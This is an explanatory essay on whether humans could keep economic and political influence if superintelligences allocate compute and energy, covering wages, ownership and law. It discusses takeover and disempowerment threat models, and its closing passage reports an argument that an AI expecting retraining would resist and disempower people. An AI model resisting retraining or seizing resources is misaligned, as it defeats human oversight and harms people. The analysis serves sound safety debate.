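# Could humans keep meaningful influence if superintelligences allocate finite compute and energy?

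## What is being divided, and what influence would mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work, from physics to running a company. If people build such systems, they may come to decide, entirely or largely, how a society uses its computing power and energy. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether people would survive this or be rich. Whether people could still shape what happens is a separate question, because a person can be safe and wealthy but have no influence beyond her own household.

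Compute is computing capacity, which economists and engineers measure in flops, or floating-point operations per second (one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication). An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its principals, meaning whoever it works for, want or would endorse. A superintelligence perfectly aligned with one company's board might do nothing for anyone else, so alignment alone does not determine how much influence people in general would keep.

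Definitions of "superintelligence" vary slightly. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses the term only for systems that reach such levels of capability by improving themselves. How systems reach those levels doesn't affect the question of how compute and energy are divided.

### Why plenty does not end scarcity

Economists call a thing scarce, however much of it there is, when using it one way means giving up another use that somebody wants, so even a very rich society can have many scarce things. A megawatt that cools a hospital cannot also train a model. Power would still be scarce if the supply doubled, as long as somebody had a use for the extra megawatts.

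The market for AI chips is a recent example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Yet the price of an hour on an AI processor rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, probably because demand from OpenAI and Anthropic grew even faster. Restrepo uses the same idea in his economic work. He assumes that compute grows without bound over time but is finite at every date, so a machine that could do a person's job may be more useful doing something else.

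If each superintelligence wanted only a few gigawatts, there would be plenty left for people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, grants that his pessimism assumes at least one superintelligence would have a use for all of the Sun's light. This assumption is not demanding, because a single system with open-ended aims would compete for every watt within its reach, even if all the others were satisfied.

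### How much there is

The Sun is by far the largest source of power within reach. It gives off about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts (386 followed by 24 zeros), according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that power, because its disc covers only that fraction of the sphere over which sunlight has spread at Earth's distance.

Human beings use very little energy by comparison. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which averages 19 terawatts, close to the round figure of 20. Human bodies need far less. Yudkowsky allows 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total power draw of the AI chips in its count at over 10 gigawatts, excluding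 the servers and data centres around them.

Figures for compute are much less certain. Restrepo cites an estimate from 2023 of 10²¹ flops for the whole world, and a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, for which he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The lower figure is already out of date. By May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Epoch AI bases this equivalence on peak 8-bit operations, and an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of those a second, so the total is roughly 4 × 10²² a second. Because 8-bit operations are less precise than those in most older counts, the fortyfold difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth.

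| Quantity | Size | Share of the Sun's output | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the Sun | 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 | Bureau of Meteorology |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Bureau of Meteorology |
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ watts | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Arithmetic from Energy Institute |
| Eight billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Yudkowsky |
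| AI chips, without servers and buildings | over 10¹⁰ watts | about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Epoch AI |
| World compute, 2023 | 10²¹ flops (estimate) | does not apply | Restrepo |
| World AI compute, 2026 | 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second (estimate) | does not apply | Arithmetic from Epoch AI |
| World compute in the long run | 10⁵⁴ flops (speculative estimate) | does not apply | Restrepo |

The share column shows that the Sun's energy is nearly inexhaustible at present rates of use, but sustained growth would change that. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that pace it would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,800 years. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. A 10-gigawatt stock of chips that kept tripling every year would reach the same limit in 35 years. Neither number is a forecast (the second would require surrounding the Sun with machinery by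 about 2060), but they show that even a large surplus would not last if any use of it kept growing exponentially.

Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum set by Landauer's principle. By Epoch AI's figures, today's chips use about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, roughly a hundred million times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Efficiency can therefore improve a great deal, but not without limit. The Sun's entire output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Reaching the 10⁵⁴ flops that Restrepo cites would therefore take the light of several million Suns, or else reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits but which nobody has made work at a useful scale. It seems wise to read that estimate as "vastly more than now" and not to rely on the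 exponent.

All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, which the machine must shed. On Earth this would matter early. If human energy use rose a hundredfold, and the extra came from fusion or from power stations in orbit, the waste heat would eventually warm the planet by roughly three degrees Celsius, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. People, who need a habitable Earth, would therefore compete with machines on its surface for both power and the planet's capacity to cool itself.

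Distance is the remaining limit. Light takes about eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun and more than four years from the nearest other star. Computers that far apart cannot work as one machine on anything urgent, and nobody at one end can supervise the other in real time.

### Survival, comfort, and having a say

An allocation of energy and compute might let a person survive, live comfortably, control her own life, or have a say in the common future. These goods require very different amounts of energy and compute.

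Survival is cheap. The 800 gigawatts in the table cover what bodies burn, though not the farms that feed them, and even a generous multiple would be a tiny part of the sunlight that already falls on Earth. Comfort costs more. Present energy supply comes to about 2,400 watts a person, some 24 times what a body runs on, and it buys a standard of living that is high in some countries and miserable in others. (About two-thirds of it goes to waste as heat, so a cleverer civilisation could provide the same comfort for less.)

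Control over one's own life means deciding where to live, with whom, and what to spend one's days on, without other people or machines overriding those decisions. It takes some resources and protection. A say in the common future means having an effect on decisions that bind everybody, such as which laws apply, which technologies go ahead, and what becomes of the rest of the solar system, and no amount of energy guarantees it.

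People already have some of these goods without the others. An inmate of a decent prison has survival and a little comfort. A permanent resident without citizenship runs her own life but in most countries can't vote in national elections. Voters in a poor democracy have a say in government but not much comfort. So a promise to provide one of these goods doesn't include the rest.

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to affect where society and its resources go, whether or not they live well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that it could arrive amid health and material prosperity. The paper also offers a test of what people would have to retain, which is a practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives,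 challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They would not need to supervise every action of a machine or understand every part of the infrastructure. A parliament that still meets but whose votes no longer change anything fails this test, while handing a task to a machine passes as long as people can take the task back.

As Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, the test does not settle how influence is distributed among people. If nine people could revise every arrangement and the other eight billion could revise none, humanity would in some sense still be in charge, but most people would not call that keeping a say.

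### An amount and a share

The resource that matters most here is flexible influence, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) as control over resources whose use the holder can decide later. Christiano cares about the flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. If a treaty guaranteed Earth its present sunlight forever, but nobody on Earth could redirect, sell or trade the light, people would have a valuable resource and almost no flexible influence.

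It also matters whether one counts the amount of energy people keep or their share of the total. If people kept one billionth of the Sun's output and divided it equally, each would have about 48 megawatts, some 20,000 times the present average energy use per person.

For food, warmth and medicine, only the amount of resources people have matters. Their share matters when they compete for something only one side can have, such as a particular orbit, a particular law or victory in a war. A rival with a billion times their resources can then outbid or outfight them, however comfortable they are. In Restrepo's economy, total wages are higher than before AI, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

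For the very long run, Christiano focuses mainly on shares of resources, because present decisions barely change how much of the universe there is to use. Colonising space a few decades sooner matters little when astronomical events take millions of millennia, so what people can mostly affect, short of causing extinction, is the relative weight of different preferences. He starts from a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, and asks whether people could expect to direct 99% of what the universe eventually becomes. They might not, because if the AI spent all its resources on long-run influence and people spent only a tenth of theirs on it, the AI's share could grow from 1% to nearly 10%.

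A share of resources is different from a share of decisions. One person, one vote gives a pauper the same weight as a billionaire, and a constitution could in principle do the same for people whose property had fallen to a billionth of the total. Whether their votes would affect decisions depends on who enforces the results.

### How an allocation comes about

One way to allocate compute and energy is to have a planner decide who gets them. Google allocates its own chips this way. By its own account, about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and the other half to its AI laboratory DeepMind and internal uses such as recommending videos. When a planner allocates, people's influence depends on whether the planner gives weight to what they want and whether they can change its instructions.

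Alternatively, owners could trade compute and energy. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and firms that need more than they own can rent it. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to use xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Under trade, people's influence depends on what they own and what they can sell. A market and a planner may well put every chip to the same use, since the competitive economy in Restrepo's model maximises output, as a planner with that goal would. But they can still differ in who receives the income, and therefore in who decides what happens next.

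The third possibility is that parties bargain under the threat of force. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy that strategy. In such a bargain, a party's share may depend more on how much it can destroy, and how little it minds the destruction, than on what it owned at the start. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal. Humans would be vulnerable in such a bargain because they need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures.

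Real allocations mix all of these. Owners trade peacefully because courts and police stop the stronger party from taking what it wants, and a government that taxes and spends is a planner that relies on the same police to enforce its orders.

The number of powers at the top matters too. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligences or coalitions hold power and none dominates. Neither determines the method of allocation, since a singleton could run a market and rivals could agree on a common plan.

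## Scarce compute could keep human work valuable

People could go on earning wages even if machines could do every job better, as long as compute is scarce. A machine busy with one job can't do another at the same time, so it may be wasteful to use compute for work that people can do. It is harder to say how high those wages would be, or whether they would give people a say in the common future.

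### The doctor and the engineer

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes this case with a small example, which he kept in his 2026 repost of the essay. Suppose a gigaflop of compute can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Judging by the medical figures alone, one would hire the AI. But that means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so it makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Together they produce $2,200. (The gigaflop is only for illustration, since one Nvidia H100 does about two million times as many operations a second.)

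The opportunity cost of a task is whatever one gives up by doing it. The producer who gives up least has a comparative advantage in the task, even if another producer does it better. In the example, the AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but the human still has the comparative advantage in medicine. Similarly, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

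The argument needs a limit that holds back the better producer but not the worse one. For the venture capitalist, that limit is time. For AI, Smith suggests compute, which human brains don't use. He says the argument would still hold if compute became cheap and plentiful, because more compute makes society richer, and a richer society finds more uses for compute. He thinks that if income per head reached $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

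That reply assumes that more compute always has something useful to do. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) models an economy with a limited stock of problems ready to be solved. While there are more problems than AI can handle, compute has a price and people earn money by saving compute. If there is more compute than the problems require, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero. An AI that needs no human help then handles every problem, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their work, which with a superintelligence would presumably mean everyone.

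Garicano thinks firms can avoid this as long as turning a vague need into a well-defined task costs less than the AI's work on it is worth. Firms would then keep creating tasks until compute was scarce again. A superintelligence with open-ended aims would also keep compute scarce, but it would compete with people for energy.

Many readers took Smith to be promising that people would always have good jobs. In the repost he says he claimed only that this was possible, and that it depends on some limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. He gives two examples, scarce compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and says that both come down to limits on data centres. The economic danger, as he now puts it, is less that AI takes all the jobs than that it takes the land and energy people need. (He favours some such limits in the long run, though in *Banning data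 centers would blow up the U.S. economy* he warns that they would do harm in the short run.)

A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, describes costs that his example omits. Workers can damage the valuable things they use. Few patients would want a human surgeon if AI surgeons had a higher success rate, and the owner of a delivery van would rather not lend it to the more dangerous driver. Explaining a job to a person might also take longer than the AI would need to do it. In Smith's example, such costs would be subtracted from the doctor's $200, and if they exceeded $200, nobody would hire her at any wage.

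### From one doctor to a whole economy

Restrepo works out what happens to wages when compute can do every kind of work. In his model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that machines use on it, and α is the compute a machine needs to replace one unit of human work. He assumes that α is finite for all work, including physical and social work, because computers can control robots and because enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. This is his definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Firms compete, so each worker earns what her work adds to total output.

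Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows forever. Examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

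As compute grows, machines would end up doing some of every kind of work that is a bottleneck to growth, possibly alongside people. Only supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, can stay entirely human. Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would have more and more of everything except food, and the shortage of food would hold back growth. It would then be worth moving some compute into farming, even though machines had a comparative advantage elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck.

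This is consistent with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. In his example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other need not. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. Machines play the role of the large country in Restrepo's economy.

Once machines do all kinds of bottleneck work, total output approaches

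Y = A × (Q + H) + N

Here Q is all the compute in the economy and A is the output that one unit of it produces. H is the total compute-equivalent of people who do work that machines also do. A worker's compute-equivalent is the compute a machine would need to replicate her most compute-intensive work. N is the output of people who do the supplementary work that machines don't do.

Human work in effect adds to the economy's supply of compute. Suppose a machine would need 50 units of compute to do an hour of a plumber's work. If the plumber does it, those 50 units are free for something else, so the economy is as well off as if it had 50 more units. If a machine would need 80 units to do an hour of another job she could do, she should switch to that job, and her hourly wage would then be 80 × A.

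People in supplementary work earn less than their compute-equivalent, because employers would automate the work if workers cost more than the compute. For example, a machine could do an hour of the work of Smith's doctor with a fifth of a gigaflop, but that compute would be worth $400 in engineering. Her hour is worth only $200, so nobody automates it, and she can earn at most $200 for it.

Smith and Restrepo differ on whether pay would keep up with wealth. In Restrepo's basic model, output grows as fast as compute, but wages level off because the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, better technology makes both people and machines more productive, so wages keep rising, but the price of compute rises at the same rate. In both versions, an hour's wage can buy at most enough compute to do an hour of the worker's own work.

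### How large the human share would be

Restrepo shows that in the long run, labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of total compute, counting each person at their compute-equivalent. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops. If that is each person's compute-equivalent, eight billion people total 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ flops. The table compares this range with three levels of machine compute.

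| Machine compute, in flops | Human share at 10¹⁶ each | Human share at 10¹⁸ each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (the 2023 estimate) | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 98.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ (the speculative long-run estimate) | 8 × 10⁻²⁷% | 8 × 10⁻²⁵% |

The row for 10²¹ shows how little compute there was in 2023 compared with human brains. It isn't a forecast of anybody's income, because the formula applies only after machines have taken on every bottleneck. But compute could match eight billion brains in 7 to 11 years if it kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025. It would have to grow by a factor of 2,000 to 200,000 from the 2026 figure of about 4 × 10²² operations a second.

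The brain estimates are a weak guide to compute-equivalents, because a machine can do the same work as a brain without imitating one. A pocket calculator uses almost no compute to do sums that would take a person minutes. A superintelligence might find methods that use similarly little compute for much of what people do.

Automating work with less compute would not necessarily lower wages. If every task came to need a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much. A worker would save a tenth as many units, each worth ten times as much, so her wage would stay the same. Her share of total compute, however, would fall about tenfold once machines had most of it. Wages would fall if the compute needed to automate the work people do best shrank faster than the compute needed for other work.

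### If compute stops growing, or some work resists it

Labour's share of income falls towards zero only if compute keeps growing. If compute stopped at 10²⁶ flops, people might keep half or more. But physical limits alone would allow far more compute. With today's chips, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 6 × 10²⁹ operations a second, which would cut the human share to between 0.014% and 1.4%. A limit low enough to preserve a large human share would have to come from the cost of building computers or from a political decision.

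The cost of computing might keep human work valuable, at least for a while. *Discussion*, a comment by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) on Restrepo's chapter, points out that microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. If neither chips nor algorithms improve, more computing costs proportionally more, and firms might stop before automating everything. The recent growth in AI compute weakens this argument for now, because firms can make up for slow improvement by buying more chips.

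Some work might also take an unusually large amount of compute to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects are much harder for computers than tasks people find difficult, such as arithmetic. Bara assumes that at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of compute, and that cognitive and physical work each account for a constant share of income. If the share for physical work is one half, the people who do that work keep half of all income however much compute there is.

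If physical work is very expensive but not impossible to automate, the protection is temporary. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The labour share falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero.

Those dates depend on an apparent error in the units. Bara sets the world's AI compute at 10²² operations a year, but the estimate he cites is 10²² a second, or about 3 × 10²⁹ a year. With that correction alone, machines in his example could already do the cognitive work and would take over the physical work in about six years. His example also has only half a million full-time workers, and replacing a realistic workforce would take much longer. The example shows how a long delay could arise, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the delay's length.

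Thompson and colleagues suggest another exception for work that people value because a human does it, such as sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. If people spent a constant fraction of their growing incomes on such work, it would keep a share of total income, as in Bara's example. But this depends on who has the money, because a superintelligence that controlled most of the world's income might have no interest in paying for it.

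### When people need what machines need

Restrepo proves that AI would not lower total wages. Suppose that 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everybody else, set up a zone where they work exactly as people did before AI. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% of the inputs produce 1% of the output. All of the old economy's output went to wages, so the zone's output would equal 1% of the old total wages. The AI economy would lose what these workers had added to it, which is 1% of its total wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't increase total output. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the zone's output, which means that total wages are at least as high with AI as they were before.

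The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, which the AI economy would have to give up. The loss would then include the value of that land and energy, and could exceed the gain even if wages had fallen. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and energy would not fall. That would not help a worker who owns no land, whose wages could still fall.

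Restrepo's comparison also favors AI, because its baseline is an economy with no computers at all. Thompson and colleagues think it is much less certain that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert part of people's jobs.

Even if total wages rose, some people could lose a great deal. Restrepo finds that wages change gradually when a shortage of compute limits automation. If automation is instead limited by not knowing how to automate a job, a worker's wage can drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that only she could do. Smith worries that comparative advantage could also shift back and forth. If medicine became a job for AI and returned to people ten years later, there might be few medical schools left to train them.

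### An energy test for wages

Energy is the most important input that people and machines share. A simple condition on wages follows by arithmetic from Restrepo's formula, though it is not a result from his chapter.

Suppose computers are cheap to build, so that energy alone limits compute. A worker's wage then can't be higher than the cost of running a machine that does the same work, which is the price of energy multiplied by the power the machine needs. Her cost of living is at least the price of energy multiplied by the power she needs to live. So whatever the price of energy, she can pay for the energy she needs only while a machine needs more power to do her work than she needs to live.

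The condition doesn't depend on how rich the economy is. If energy became a thousand times more expensive, the highest possible wage and the cost of living would both rise a thousandfold.

A person's energy needs can be measured as the 100 watts her body uses or as 2.5 kilowatts, roughly the present energy supply per person. The table applies both figures to three estimates of the compute equivalent to one worker, assuming 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation, as on today's chips. The lowest estimate is the top of Bara's range for a language model like GPT-4 when it reasons.

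| Compute-equivalent of the work | Power a machine needs today | Could the wage pay for 100 watts? | Could the wage pay for 2.5 kilowatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ flops | 3 watts | No | No |
| 10¹⁶ flops | 3 kilowatts | Yes, until chips are 30 times as efficient | Yes, until chips are 1.2 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁸ flops | 300 kilowatts | Yes, until chips are 3,000 times as efficient | Yes, until chips are 120 times as efficient |

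These results are too favourable to people in one respect. A person needs energy all week but works for only about a quarter of it, while a machine needs power only when working. Accounting for this divides the machine's average power, and the efficiency gains in the table, by about four. At 10¹⁶ flops, the wage would then already be too low to pay for 2.5 kilowatts. Wages would also have to support children and retired people.

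Other simplifications make the results too harsh. The figures cover chips running at full speed and leave out servers and cooling, so real machines need more power. Computers are also expensive to build. Smith cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy is not the main constraint on compute. As long as a machine costs much more than its electricity, people can earn much more than the condition allows. Workers can also move to whatever work needs the most compute, which would probably be physical. Bara puts real-time robotics at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ flops, far above his figures for reasoning.

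Counting on these margins for long would be risky. Today's chips are so far from the physical minimum that every efficiency gain in the table is probably physically possible. And if superintelligences learned to build computers cheaply, the price of a machine would move closer to the price of its energy.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If land and energy are fixed while the number of AI workers grows, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall. Better technology can outweigh this for many years, but Barnett doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

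When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence forever, because some workers would die and the rest would earn more. With AI workers, the minimum is the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than a human needs. Barnett guessed in January 2025 that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. His forecast covered only wages, and he expected that people might live well on other income.

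### Why people might not go the way of horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that comparative advantage didn't protect. They were good at pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that the main problem was the city land used for stables and the time people spent on horses, both of which became more profitable in other uses. Feed mattered less because food was getting cheaper.

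Yudkowsky uses the horses to show what Ricardo's theory leaves out, which is that a horse can be useful without its work paying for its hay. In his illustration of the theory, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves one of them an hour of work out of 26 and the other five hours out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both populations survive and keep what they have. It doesn't show that the gains from trade are enough to live on.

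It also doesn't show that the stronger side will prefer trade to taking. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. A superintelligence would compare what people could make for it with some amount of sunlight to what it could make with the same sunlight. He thinks it would be odd if what people made were worth more to it. This objection is stronger than the one about low wages, because it would apply even if people could earn enough to live on while they kept their land.

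In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) thinks people differ from horses in important ways. Engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at everything horses could do, but AI might do the work of a thousand software engineers and only two economists. People could therefore specialise where they are least behind, and more AI would help them produce more. Tabarrok adds that people benefit from new technology and equipment because they can use it, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. He also expects people to own the AIs and to spend much of the income on things that other people make.

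The point about uneven abilities is persuasive while compute is still scarce. But Restrepo's model allows for uneven abilities, since α can differ for every task, and it still produces a ceiling on wages. Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, an extra hour of human work is worth a fixed amount of compute, however uneven AI's abilities are. Tabarrok himself says that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because prices could fall faster than output rises.

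Tractors also don't change the energy condition if an AI can drive one too. The remaining difference between people and horses, and probably the most important, is ownership, since horses could not own shares in car companies. But people who live on income from AI are living off their property, and their work may contribute little. Tabarrok calls his argument plausible, not a proof. He would worry, for example, about a future in which fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers without making society much richer.

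### What a wage could influence

A wage gives people some influence over what the economy produces, because firms make things that people will pay for. If people can save part of their wage, they can also decide later how to use that influence. But someone who needs her whole wage for food and energy has nothing to save. Even a comfortable wage would buy at most the compute needed to do the worker's job, while total compute kept growing. The world's workers together would then direct a shrinking share of economic activity with their wages.

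Workers can also exert influence by refusing to work. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in his AI economy "we would not be missed". Assuming 10¹⁶ flops per person, his formula implies that a strike by everyone could cut output by up to 44% if machines had 10²⁶ flops of compute, but by only about 0.014% if they had the 6 × 10²⁹ that all of Earth's sunlight could power today. In that second case, people might earn more than ever, but their strike would be too small to force anyone to negotiate.

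High wages may even depend on workers having political influence from a source other than their work. All of Restrepo's results on wages rest on the assumption that workers earn what their work adds to output, but Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to pay them less. People would then need redistribution to maintain their standard of living, and they would have to get it from the owners without being able to threaten an effective strike.

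## Ownership and law could preserve human shares

People whose work nobody needs could still direct a great deal of compute and energy if they owned it. Retired people with savings already live off what they own. The owner of a data centre can choose what it computes even if nobody would pay for her work. She can also sell it, rent it out or put off deciding, so she has flexible influence in Christiano's sense.

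Ownership would preserve people's influence only if AIs respected human property and human holdings grew about as fast as other owners', and critics doubt that either would happen.

### What money could buy

At present, money is surprisingly bad at buying results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed, and for most of its history it had more money, yet SpaceX is far ahead. A rich person who wants a rocket or a theorem has to find talented people, and it is hard to judge talent without having some. The best people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary.

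AI would remove most of these obstacles. If one system were an outstanding researcher, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of it, and the copies would probably work on whatever project they were given. Owners of capital, meaning money and the factories and data centres it buys, could then turn it into results more reliably than ever. They would gain influence over what gets built and discovered, and people who work for a living would lose it.

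The same change would close the usual route to influence for people without money. Investors now give large sums to unknown founders because they need the founders' abilities. With AI, they could fund hundreds of start-ups without founders. Politics might change less, since voters probably want human politicians. The result could resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everybody is comfortable but a family's position depends on what it owned when AI replaced human labor.

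### Who would own the economy

Most people own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask who would get the income once machines could do all the work. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

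They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little to what she can do. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less, while the labor needed to use it became more valuable and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

Robots would break this mechanism because they could do the work as well as serve as the tools, which would change capital from a complement to labour into a substitute for it. Investors would no longer run short of workers, so extra capital would keep its value, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Wages could still be high in absolute terms, as they are in Restrepo's model, but they would no longer move the distribution of income back towards equality.

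The starting distribution of ownership would then matter greatly. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families' main asset is often a house, which can't be used to build robots or train models. The five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute are all publicly traded, but few people own enough of their shares to matter. Many younger AI companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them while they are growing fastest.

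Small differences between owners would also compound. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same. (The right amount is roughly what the Kelly rule recommends, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Investors who take less risk fall behind, and those who take far more tend to lose everything.)

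Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with cheap labour. Oil or minerals would help only a little at first, because natural resources account for about 5% of world income. That share might stay low for a long time, but Trammell and Patel presume it would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet. So the best things to own in the very long run might be land and the sunlight that falls on it.

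Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks whether any of this matters if machines can give everybody whatever they want. Like Tabarrok, he expects people to keep paying for things that other people make. This is a reasonable answer to worries about comfort but a weaker one to worries about influence.

Trammell and Patel think a majority with little capital could still have a say. They would tax capital heavily, which would require the majority to still have political power. Some scholars believe democracy spread because industry needed workers, and would fade if that need ended. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that AI may spread this ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They don't recommend blackmail, but they think a society with some imagination could find ways to keep this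 kind of power widely shared.

I find this unpersuasive as a replacement for the strike.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. He adds that if the threat did work, large populations of free people would become a danger that such a state would have reason to reduce.

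### Why AIs might respect human property

So far the owners have been human. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson explains why much more capable machines might respect that ownership. He compares living among them to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares more about whether her new neighbours will leave her savings alone than about whether they share her values. Hanson thinks that if machines used the same law among themselves as they used with people, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

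Superintelligences with different goals would need some law of ownership, since fighting over every power station would waste energy and destroy stations. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how such law could also protect owners too weak to defend themselves. It treats law as a large group's commitment to side with the victim whenever some members try to rob others. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority then has to persuade most of the group to switch sides at once, and each member they approach might report them.

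A successful robbery would also set a precedent. Members who helped rob the weakest group might be robbed next, so many of them would prefer to leave that group alone. AIs might similarly expect newer models to overtake them, which would give them reason to oppose a rule that lets the more capable take property from the less capable.

Ownership and law could preserve human shares even if AIs are not kind, but only if many AIs have comparable power. If three systems together were as strong as everyone else combined, they could conspire far more easily than millions could, and a single system stronger than all the rest would not need to conspire.

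### From attack to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that people would be safer if AIs could own property too. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer will want to retrain or replace it. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, and because governments would side with the developer, it also has reason to disempower people in general.

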